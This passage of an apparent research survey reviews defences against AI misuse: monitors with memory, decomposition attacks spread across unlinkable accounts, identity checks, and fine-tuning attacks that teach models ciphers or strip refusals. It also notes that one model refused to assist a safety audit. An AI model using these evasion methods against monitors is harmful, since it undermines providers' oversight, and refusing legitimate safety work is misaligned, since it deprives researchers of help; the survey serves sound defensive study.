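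Most of the alarms were false, so this is far from a usable defence. When one prompt in a hundred was harmful and the monitor was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, 98.5% of the alarms from the single-prompt filter were false, compared with 87% when the monitor used the history. At one prompt in a thousand, the figures were 99.7% and 86%. The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they always equal one minus the precision, so they are the share of alarms that are false, not the share of innocent users who get flagged. Across all the mixtures tested, the monitor with a history raised roughly five to nine alarms for every correct one. That could help a provider decide which accounts a person should review, but it would be a terrible basis for automatic bans.

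Most real users never ask about pathogens, so their prompts should be easier to clear than the WMDP biology questions in this test. But attackers are surely much rarer among real customers than among the simulated users, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Brown and colleagues also found that an attacker who mixes in enough harmless requests can drive up false alarms for every classifier they tried.

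### Monitors that follow a conversation

Providers already use some context when checking for misuse. Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and red teams got past them by scattering a request across one long prompt or having the model answer in coded language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that judges each answer in the context of the conversation so far. In a trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no single jailbreak got answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in as much detail as an undefended model gives. This is strong evidence that the classifier resists jailbreaks, but its context is limited to one conversation, so it doesn't address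 the questions that Brown's attacker asks in separate ones.

Having a second model read every step of an agent's work is slow and expensive, which is one reason to limit what a monitor sees. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead trained a small classifier on the internal activity of the deployed model as it produces each word. Calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless agent runs, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful segments, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the classifier on an extra processor slowed the service's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Scores that take little compute could help select what a stateful monitor stores, but such a classifier can catch only segments that look harmful.

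### Later benchmarks for monitors with memory

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare monitors that judge each piece of a task alone with monitors that also see a history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) simulates attacks spread over many sessions, mostly against companies' own AI agents. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) simulates users who assemble a phishing kit or a crude incendiary weapon piece by piece. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) contains about 6,200 generated transcripts of agents at work, and a split task unfolds within a single transcript. The table gives each benchmark's comparison.

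| Benchmark | Attacks caught without history | With history | False alarms without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azarafrooz | 14 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 9 of 14 difficult harmless cases | 3 of 14 |
| Isak and Dressman | 44.6% | 75.0% | 4% of alarms | about 5% of alarms |
| Pramod and colleagues | 78.4% | 95.6% | at most 10% of harmless transcripts | at most 10% |

All three favour memory, but Azarafrooz's result depends on what the monitor's memory contains. A monitor that read the complete log of every session caught 13 of the 26 attacks, one fewer than the monitor with no memory, although the log fitted easily within the model's limits. The monitor that caught 19 used the same model but read at most 50 selected entries. The numbers are small, and the test was designed to be hard for the monitor with no memory, because another model had rewritten suspicious sessions until that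 monitor passed as many of them as possible. Comparing the full log with the selection is more informative, and suggests that a provider can't solve the problem just by giving a model everything a user has written.

Isak and Dressman first checked that splitting a task still worked on newer models. Across nine models and 1,080 runs, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task came in one message, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% over separate sessions. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. Splitting made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced no phishing page, phishing email or component of the crude incendiary weapon in any format. These success rates don't measure uplift, because nobody tested what the attacker could have done without the models, which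 is probably quite a lot in the case of the incendiary weapon.

Their monitor, Magnet, ignores what users say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. For each session *j*, a model reads the assistant's output and fills in a vector *v*ⱼ with a 1 for every listed component that the output supplies and a 0 for the rest. The user's inventory *V* combines the sessions:

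*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₘ

Components stay in the inventory once added, so harmless sessions can't dilute the record. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of the components listed for any attack. A reviewer can then check which components the user has and in which sessions they appeared.

Magnet does only slightly better than simpler memory. A monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72% of the attacks, three points below Magnet, and that gap could be chance in a set of 336 cases. Magnet also can't recognise an attack whose components nobody has listed. Liao and colleagues try to avoid fixed lists by searching past queries for ones that serve the same purpose as the new query. Ordinary text search does this badly because the parts of one project can have little in common. For example, someone building a robot may ask about battery chemistry,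 motor torque and sensor calibration. A small search model trained to match purposes did better than much larger general-purpose ones, and a filter caught more harmful queries when given its results.

Magnet's precision of roughly 95% would also be lower in use. If half of the test cases were attacks, as the description of a balanced set suggests, Magnet flagged about 3.6% of the innocent users. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker. Among those 10,000 users, Magnet would flag about 360 innocent people and have a 75% chance of catching the attacker, or more than 450 false alarms per attacker caught. A provider could reduce false alarms by requiring a more complete inventory before raising one, but it would then miss more attacks.

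### A proposal for a common benchmark

These results are hard to compare because each group uses its own attacks, unit of detection and measure of false alarms. Pramod and colleagues propose putting different threats into one format and scoring every monitor by the same rule. Their benchmark combines decomposition with prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches an agent through something it reads, such as an email. They tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

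The combined test exposed a weakness that a test of decomposition alone would have missed. A monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation scored an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks but 0.52 on injections, barely better than chance. When the researchers had it judge the agent's latest action instead, with the same history, it scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections.

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses also measures when a monitor first flags a harmful transcript. Each such transcript has a marked window [*E*, *O*], where *E* is the agent's first commitment to something harmful and *O* is the step that carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. The monitor that caught 95.6% of split tasks earned credit on 17% of them, and the best configuration earned it on 50%. When monitors missed credit, it was nearly always because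 the first flag came too early.

This rule seems too strict for misuse by a customer. Flagging a real attacker early does little harm if the monitor stays within its limit for flagging harmless transcripts, and most of the early flags that the researchers inspected were reactions to preparatory steps. Their test with refusals seems too strict in a similar way. On most models, monitors flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent had declined the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because no harm followed, but a provider deciding whether to keep serving an account might well want to know about the attempt.

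The benchmark is entirely synthetic. One open-weight model, Gemma 4, wrote the agents' messages and simulated every tool, and other models marked where the windows on split tasks begin. When two of them marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of cases. The setting may also partly explain the high detection rates, because an agent carrying out a task has to take visible actions, while Brown's attacker only collects answers and combines them in private.

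Brown's stateful monitor and Magnet both rely on the attacker staying with one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could switch accounts, but argue that doing so takes money and effort and may look unusual. They also note that Anthropic disrupted a real espionage campaign partly by banning its accounts, and they suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts more expensive. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) finds that stronger protection necessarily blocks more innocent requests when a provider can't link the attacker's accounts and ordinary customers also use new accounts.

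## One user behind many accounts (Sun and colleagues, 2026)

When one person splits a task across several accounts that the service can't link, a monitor that keeps a separate record for each account can judge only fragments of the task. Bowen Sun and four colleagues study this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They prove a limit on how well any monitor can do, then test ten policies on programming tasks.

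### Linkable groups and access coalitions

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect using account details, timing, network routing and any other records it keeps. An access coalition is the person or people who pool the answers. Whether harm results depends on the coalitions, but the service can identify only the linkable groups, and the two may not match. One person with three unconnected accounts is a single coalition spread over three linkable groups, while ten colleagues who share an office login form one linkable group that may contain ten coalitions.

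Suppose a harmful program needs three ordinary functions, A, B and C, and three new accounts each request one of them on the same morning. The accounts might belong to a student, a shopkeeper and a retired engineer who have never met, or they might all belong to one attacker, who combines the functions on a private computer. The wording, order, timing and account details are identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies on them has to make the same decisions in both. Blocking the request for C would turn away the engineer in the first case, while allowing all three requests would let the attacker build the program in the second.

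A more sophisticated monitor has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues prove that anything the service computes from its own record of the requests, such as a draft answer, a suspicion score or a reading of the model's internal activity, is also the same in both worlds. The service may use these signals to judge more accurately what a request provides, but it can't tell from them who will combine the answers.

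### The best defence against a single attempt

The proof assumes an ideal defender who has the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and a perfect understanding of which operation, or piece of functionality, each request provides, but who does not know the coalitions. No real monitor with the same records can do better. The attacker fixes a plan in advance and requests each operation once.

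The defender's job is difficult because ordinary users request the same operations for harmless purposes. The crucial assumption is that the defender can't tell these requests from the attacker's, so every request for a given operation is equally likely to be the attacker's.

Take an operation with *c* matched harmless requests and one request from the attacker. If the defender blocks the attacker's request with probability *p*, it must block each of the others with the same probability, which means *c* × *p* false blocks on average. Blocking one necessary operation is enough to stop a task, so the defender should choose the operation with the fewest harmless requests. Adding up these smallest numbers over all the tasks gives *D*, the number of harmless requests that the defender must block to stop every task. If it blocks an expected number *B*, the lowest attack success it can achieve is

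max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

Attack success here means the attacker's chance of completing the least protected task. The defender can reach this limit with a very crude policy. The defender tosses a weighted coin once, then either blocks every request for the chosen operations, with probability *B*/*D*, or blocks nothing.

In the paper's balanced example, 91 tasks require 365 operations in total, and each operation has one matched harmless request. Stopping a task therefore means blocking one harmless request, so *D* = 91. Full protection blocks 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%. If a provider will block no more than 1% of them, *B* = 3.65 and attack success is still 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. The results are slightly better for the defender with the 10 to 53 harmless requests per operation that the researchers actually collected. Full protection then blocks 17.54% of harmless requests,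 and a 1% limit leaves attack success at about 94%.

### Regular customers and repeated attempts

The defender can do much better if ordinary users are recognisable. A monitor can then block the first request for a chosen operation from any linkable group it hasn't seen before. If all the harmless requests for that operation come from one stable group, the monitor blocks that group once and allows it from then on, while still blocking an attacker who arrives unfamiliar. On the 91 tasks, this stops every attack and blocks about 0.80% of the harmless requests, or one per task. If ordinary users are also unfamiliar each time, the monitor can't use familiarity to tell them from the attacker, and the share of harmless requests blocked returns to 17.54%.

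Real customers presumably fall somewhere in between. The researchers randomly sorted the harmless requests into groups in 800 ways, ensuring that no innocent user had all the parts of a harmful program. With a 1% limit on false blocks, this kind of rule left a median attack success rate of 80%, with 90% of the results between 36% and 91%. Public data don't show how real customers' requests group together, so only the providers could say which figure best describes their own service.

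The advantage also depends on the attacker having only one attempt. Let *r* be the best chance that a necessary request gets through. After *R* independent attempts, the attacker has obtained that operation with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴿ

This probability approaches 1 as the attempts increase, unless *r* is zero. If *r* is 5%, it reaches 92% after 50 attempts. The provider can make *r* zero only by always blocking the operation, including for ordinary users who look the same. Even with the stable groups described above, a provider that limits false blocks to 1% can hold attack success to zero for one attempt, but no lower than 37% for two and 92% for sixteen.

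The attacker also learns more from each decision than the provider does. The attacker sees when a request is blocked, but the provider doesn't find out whether it stopped an attack or turned away a legitimate customer. In simulations, an attacker who learned from these outcomes had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

Some of the damage from retries arises because ordinary users retry too, and the formula counts each of their failed retries as another false block. Sun and colleagues also derive a version that counts only the harmless tasks for which the user never gets an answer, and that version does not depend on the number of attempts. A provider willing to refuse a few customers every time they ask could therefore keep more protection than the per-request figures indicate.

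### Ten policies on executable tasks

The service in the experiment would have had a perfect score on a refusal test, because two commercial models refused all 491 synthetic harmful programming tasks when the researchers submitted them directly. An open-weight model that does not refuse requests then split each task into two to six parts, sent them to the service separately and combined the answers. For 262 tasks, this produced a working program that the open-weight model had failed to write alone. The main set consists of the 91 tasks with at least ten matched harmless requests per operation, for a total of 11,393 harmless requests. A harmless request counted as matched only if the resulting code passed the same automatic tests as the code from the attacker's request.

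The ten policies were no defence, two filters that judge single requests, six monitors that use earlier requests, and one policy with a perfect map from requests to operations. Two of the six monitors adapt published ones that work across accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to recognise requests that serve the same hidden purpose. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review.

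A policy counted as usable if it blocked no more than 1% of matched harmless requests and no more than 0.5% of unrelated ones, most of which came from real chatbot conversations. The researchers chose the thresholds on one set of tasks and tested the policies on 11 families of tasks that they had not used to train or tune any defence. The table gives the results for a single attempt.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked |
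|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word-based filter | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a filter for single requests | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate (adapted) | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts (adapted from Brown) | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging neutral summaries of past requests | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known operations | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Model judging the request with related history | 48.6% | 19.0% |
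| Model judging a running summary | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Perfect recognition with one shared memory | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy that respected both limits left attack success at 99% or higher. When the attacker could retry and harmless requests for the same operations were plentiful, attack success reached 100% by the second attempt. On task families more like the training data, the best usable policy lowered it only to 97.6%. These percentages cover only tasks that the attacker could complete when nobody was defending. Splitting the task failed for 47% of the original 491 tasks.

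With perfect recognition and one memory for all users, the policy stopped every attack but blocked a quarter of the harmless requests. With a separate memory for each linkable group, it stopped no attacks and blocked no one. A reference policy that also had information on who pooled the answers would stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests. A better understanding of the requests therefore could not make up for the missing information about who receives the answers.

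### Are real attackers this hard to tell apart?

The experiment gives little evidence about how well real attackers blend in, because its design makes the attacker indistinguishable. The researchers fixed the stream of requests and then rotated which of the matched requests counted as the attacker's, so a monitor had almost no way of favouring the right one. This is a fair test of what follows if attackers are indistinguishable from other users. One check offers some support for that assumption. After the researchers deleted a template that appeared in every harmless request, none of the policies' suspicion scores reliably separated the original attack requests from the harmless ones.

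The monitors were also fairly weak. Four of them used a model with only 2 billion parameters, which read at most the first 400 characters of each request. The harmless requests had a median length of more than 6,000 characters and opened with a long background passage, so the model hardly ever reached the actual question. A serious provider could surely build better monitors, so the poor scores of these four are weak evidence about monitoring in general. The proof doesn't depend on those scores.

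Brown and colleagues got more encouraging results in 2026. They hid split cyberattacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations, and their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. With only ten times as many harmless conversations, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks, with false alarms in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. It also caught repeated jailbreaks during two months of red teaming, because the testers reused similar attempts under different accounts.

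These findings are compatible with the proof. Brown's harmless traffic was ordinary coding and web tasks, which the researchers didn't select to match the attackers' requests. An attack also counted as caught once the monitor had blocked any one of its harmful requests, whereas Sun's attacker fails only if a necessary part never gets through. TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful purposes in its original test with false positives below 0.2%, but that test did not include harmless users who wanted the same pieces as the attackers. Careless attackers leave traces that a monitor can follow across accounts, but nobody has yet shown that this works against patient attackers whose requests look like everyone else's.

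Programming is probably a hard field to defend because so many people need the same ordinary functions. When the replay on unseen families included only one harmless request for each attack request, two monitors reduced the attacker's first-attempt success to 40% and 65%, though success rose to 84% and 100% by the fifth attempt. A defence might work better than the main results suggest in a specialised area of biology, where fewer ordinary users ask the same questions, but the researchers tested only programming.

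The 1% limit is a choice too, and it applies only to matched harmless requests, which made up 0.061% of all harmless traffic in one replay. There, perfect recognition with a shared memory would stop every first attempt while blocking about a quarter of the matched harmless requests, or one in 6,500 of all harmless requests. Sun and colleagues object that counting unrelated traffic makes a policy's error rate look lower without helping anyone it blocks. That is a good reason not to refuse a quarter of programmers' legitimate requests for common functions. But a provider might accept that rate in a narrow and very dangerous field, especially if it could vet the affected researchers and let them through.

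It is also unclear how much uplift the attacker gained. The open-weight model that failed these tasks alone had 35 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test whether a larger free model could have completed them. In Brown's 2025 benchmark, a better free model removed all the measured uplift from GPT-5.

### Linking accounts by behaviour or by identity

Finally, the proof assumes that the attacker can keep obtaining new identities that the provider can't link to each other. The defence could be restored if the provider linked accounts reliably or if new identities became expensive. The other possibility is to control how customers use the answers.

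A provider can try to link accounts by comparing how their users behave. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, applied this approach to attacks on a company's separate AI agents, comparing writing habits and sequences of tool calls. Given two sessions from one attacker's campaign and two unrelated sessions, their method rated the first pair as more similar 82% of the time. That is well above chance, but the method would be hard to use on a large service. Ten thousand sessions form about 50 million pairs, so wrongly linking 1% of unrelated pairs would produce roughly half a million false links. The researchers also left out attackers who can see the method's scores and adapt to them. The technique could also link accounts that an innocent person keeps separate for good reasons, such as one for work and another for questions about an illness.

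Identity documents provide much stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests vetting users who want access to a model with dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and dangerous uses. Companies already do some of this. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to show a physical government photo ID and take a live selfie to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes business checks, identity checks or both for certain models and features. When OpenAI introduced such checks in 2025, each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). That limits the supply of new verified organisations to about four a year per ID.

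How much these identity checks help depends on who has to pass them. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its new policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged, and that they could use the check to appeal. But in Sun's problem, none of the accounts looks suspicious enough to flag. A check on sensitive capabilities may also miss them, because the parts of a split task are ordinary requests. To link these accounts, a provider would have to check nearly everyone who uses the strong model. Even then, it would know who holds each account but not who receives the answers, and several people could each pass the check honestly and share the answers they get.

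Identity verification considerably reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's policy covers a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic states that it neither copies them to its systems nor trains models on them. Users still have to trust both companies with documents that are hard to replace after a breach. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports wider concern about how much identity data such vendors accumulate, and notes that Anthropic has not disclosed what share of users will face the check.

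Some people will also lose access. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs or temporary paper ones, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions to its process. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* reported complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. These drawbacks seem easier to justify for a small number of dangerous capabilities than for general use, but the checks would defend best against split tasks if they covered general use.

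### Limits on identities that don't require a name

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that an issuer, such as a government, gives to each person at most once. When the holder signs up to a service, the credential produces a pseudonym that works only there. The service can then recognise a returning user, limit them to one account or suspend them for good without learning their name, and the issuer can't trace what they do.

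Within one service, this would provide most of the links between accounts that Sun's defender lacks, though people could still pool answers or lend their credentials. It is designed not to link users across services, so two companies could not discover that each had answered part of the same task. Adler and colleagues also warn that people without a credential could lose access to services, and that users might speak less freely if they didn't trust the system's privacy protections.

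Anonymous rate limits reveal even less about the user. *STAR* (2026) concerns ways to cap each user's requests without letting the service link those requests to each other, for example when people ask an AI system about their health. Such a cap would restrict retries, but a monitor would have no request history to judge. The cap would also do little against a first attempt. On the unseen task families, an attacker facing no defence needed about 3.5 requests per task, far below any cap that ordinary customers would tolerate.

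A cost for each new identity falls mainly on people who use an identity briefly and discard it. Suppose getting verified costs $20 in money and effort. A regular customer who makes 1,000 requests pays two cents per request, while an attacker whose task takes 3.5 requests, each from a new identity, pays about $70 per task. This would discourage large-scale misuse and long series of retries, and bans would force the attacker to spend time on replacements. It would hardly deter a well-funded attacker with one valuable target, and a fee high enough to do so would exclude many students and people in poorer countries.

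Controlling how people use the answers avoids the identity problem. Sun and colleagues mention restricted tools, permissions limited to a particular purpose and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running code. If customers could run generated code only in the provider's sandbox, the provider could see when someone combined the parts, or prevent it. But most programmers want to run code on their own machines, and many would object to a provider inspecting the whole project. A sandbox also can't contain a written explanation, because anyone who can read it can copy it.

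## Fine-tuning services for closed models

A fine-tuning service lets a customer modify a closed model. The customer uploads example prompts with the answers they want, the provider trains a copy of its model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy. The model stays closed because the weights never leave the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends starting with about 50 examples.

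Most customers want a model that does one job consistently. Google Cloud recommends training on examples for tasks such as classifying documents, extracting names, and writing in a fixed format or a company's own tone. A tuned model also works with shorter instructions, so each request costs less and gets a faster response.

Fine-tuning a closed model on a customer's dataset produces a different model from the one the developer tested. The training can weaken the refusals measured in the release tests, even if the customer never meant it to. If the dataset contains many answered requests and no refusals, the model may learn to answer any request. In a 2024 policy brief, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, judged that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. One important difference is that the provider of a closed model can inspect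 the training data, the finished model and every later request.

### Checks before, during and after training

Providers check the training data first. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a filter that searches the uploaded file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the filter finds any of these above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails.

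Microsoft and OpenAI also check models after fine-tuning. Microsoft's system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks its deployment if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI scores each tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats and instructions for self-harm, and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any one category.

Monitoring begins once the customer uses the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes identifiers that a business can attach to requests from each of its users. If OpenAI suspects abuse, it can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block that user. Google added similar identifiers in November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, partly so that one user's violation does not have to lead to action against a whole project.

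Both companies check the tuned model with refusal tests or similar tests. Neither lists a test of how well the model performs dangerous tasks, so they would detect a gain in skill only if the model also produced forbidden content.

### Why single examples reveal too little

A filter that reads training examples one at a time can catch a file full of bomb recipes. But training also picks up patterns across the whole file that may not be visible in any one example. For instance, a model can learn never to refuse from many examples of compliance, even if no single example teaches this. Glukhov's argument from composition applies here too, except that the training process assembles the parts, so the user doesn't have to.

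Several studies in 2024 and 2025, including *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), found that customers could remove the safeguards from fine-tunable models offered by leading companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Murphy and colleagues believed that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attack, but knew of no defence that would guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. Two defence studies from 2025 better indicate how much protection a provider can achieve.

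### Monitoring a model that the attacker has trained

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studies attackers who train a model to communicate in code, so that neither a person nor a filter recognises the harmful content. Its Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) contains seven models tuned for such attacks, each with a different encoding. It also contains models tuned for ordinary purposes, such as general chat and predicting what proteins do, to measure false alarms. All are versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that stood in for a closed one.

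The researchers compared four monitors. The first was OpenAI's standard content filter. The second was a Claude model without the attacker's training, and the third was the tuned model itself, judging its own input. Both models were told to watch for coded messages. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier of a model's internal activity, like those Alfano and colleagues later built for cyber misuse. The table gives the percentage of harmful coded prompts that each monitor caught. Five of the encodings produce visibly scrambled text, and two produce text that reads as ordinary language.

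| Monitor | Scrambled text (five encodings) | Ordinary-looking text, A | Ordinary-looking text, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claude | 100 | 45.8 | 80.7 |
| The tuned model itself | 99.7–99.9 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Probe | 96.8–100 | 100 | 99.3 |

The content filter was ineffective, and Claude was reliable only where the text looked odd. The probe had the best results on the difficult encodings. It was also at least 99.6% accurate on the ordinary customers' models, while Claude's accuracy fell to 83.0% on one set of chat prompts.

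Youstra and colleagues kept three encodings out of the probe's training to test whether it could detect unfamiliar attacks. It caught 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the prompts in them. These results are impressive, but the unseen attacks were fairly similar to the seen ones. Two were variants of encodings in the training set. The third counted as a new family, but like most of the training encodings, it simply substituted symbols for letters. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse, and adding a single family of encodings to the training produced most of the improvement. A provider would therefore need some idea of what attackers are doing.

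The benchmark also can't show whether the probe detects harm or just coded text, because every coded prompt in the test was harmful. A monitor that flagged all coded text would have scored 100%. Such a monitor might be good enough for many providers, since few customers need to write to a model in cipher, but the result would then be less relevant to attacks that don't use coded text.

The attacker in this setting chooses the training data, which shapes the model's internal activity. The researchers did not test the probe against an attacker who knows about it and trains the model to evade it, or against a newer kind of attack in which even the answers look harmless. They did find about 100 independent patterns of activity that each perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, which suggests that a provider could make evasion harder by running several probes.

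### Auditing the whole job

A monitor of this kind works while people use the model, whereas *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) presents an auditor meant to catch the attack before deployment. The auditor is an AI agent that can read the training data, question the model from before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It forms a guess about what the data teaches, tests the guess on the fine-tuned model, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The stronger Opus 4 would have been difficult to use because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material.

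They tested the auditor on eight attacks of different kinds and five harmless jobs, with 20 audits of each. All the models came from OpenAI's real fine-tuning service, and the attacks had evaded the defences then in place. The table shows the percentage of attack audits in which the auditor raised the alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
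| Standard benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Questions to both models only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data, questions and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by a further agent | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

The test in the first row resembles the one that providers run on a finished model, and it missed four attacks in five. A model can answer standard requests safely and still misbehave when a prompt follows a pattern it learned from the training data. The auditor did far better once it could adapt its questions to that data.

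The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on a single audit. There were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of attacks when the researchers allowed one false alarm and 6.2% when they allowed none. The setup with ten audits and a reviewer looks more dependable, because it caught about half the attacks at either setting. The five harmless datasets are also too few to represent what a provider's customers upload.

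An average over eight attacks probably also overstates the auditor's reliability. The auditor caught every attack at least some of the time, but a competent attacker would choose the kind it caught least often. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the auditor with irrelevant material, but they expect that a more skilled attacker might succeed.

If one tuning job in 1,000 were an attack, the auditor at the 1% setting would raise about 18 false alarms for every attack it caught. That ratio is more manageable for tuning jobs than for chat messages, because tuning jobs are much rarer and already take minutes or hours, so a person could review the flagged ones. Some of the false alarms also had a basis. For instance, a model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent.

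Customers already complain about wrongful blocks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer reported that a dataset that had passed the safety test later failed with identical settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to fix the problem. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean file as unsafe without explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how common such errors are.

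### What customers can still tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its timeline, organisations that had never tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and inactive customers lost it in July. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January, along with the models they came from. The timeline gives no reason for the closure, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI considered tuning too dangerous. Microsoft planned to keep offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026, and to run the tuned models until March 2027.

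Anthropic never opened its strongest models to tuning. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced a tuning service for Claude 3 Haiku, then Anthropic's most compact model. Bedrock was the only fully managed service for tuning any Claude model. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that AWS stopped accepting new tuning jobs in March 2026 and shut the model down in September in the only region where customers could tune it. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed no other Claude model that customers could tune.

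Google, by contrast, is expanding its tuning service. In October 2026, Google Cloud made tuning generally available for three models in the Gemini 3 family, and in November it added Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four belong to the faster, cheaper Flash line. Google released several Gemini 4 models in the same two months but had not announced tuning for them in its release notes by 23 November. Customers can also use reinforcement learning, supplying a rule for scoring answers instead of the answers themselves. Both defence studies covered only training on examples.

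### Do release tests cover tuned versions?

Developers usually publish a system card, the safety report for a new model, before customers have fine-tuned the model, so the card can't cover each customer's version. It can still report tests of a helpful-only version, which roughly show what an attacker would get by training the refusals away. Those tests don't show what capabilities the attacker could add by training the model on specialised material. To measure that, the developer would have to do such training itself and then repeat the capability tests.

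Murphy and colleagues want developers to test every tunable model before as well as after safety training, include fine-tuning attacks in the tests, and assess the risk as if the model would help with any request. OpenAI states that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but its published list of checks consists of the 13 content categories.

The question matters little in practice for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic as long as customers can't tune them, but it does matter for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A refusal score for the standard version of that model would provide very little information about the versions that businesses have trained since November.

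### Limiting tuning to models with open-weight rivals

A provider could avoid relying on detection by offering tuning only for models that are little stronger than the best open-weight ones. An attacker can already download an open-weight model and train away its refusals. The uplift from a tuning service is therefore

*p*(*M*_D) − *p*(*O*)

where *p*(*M*_D) is the attacker's success rate with the tuned closed model and *p*(*O*) is the rate with the best altered open one. If the two models are about equally good at the attacker's task, the difference is small even when every check fails. The provider would also need only one comparison per model, instead of an audit of every job.

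The comparison has to cover each dangerous field separately. A small model might trail the open-weight ones in general ability and still be better at biology, perhaps because its developer trained it on more scientific text. The rule also limits only the risk added beyond that of open-weight models, so if those become dangerous, it would permit fine-tuning of equally dangerous closed models.

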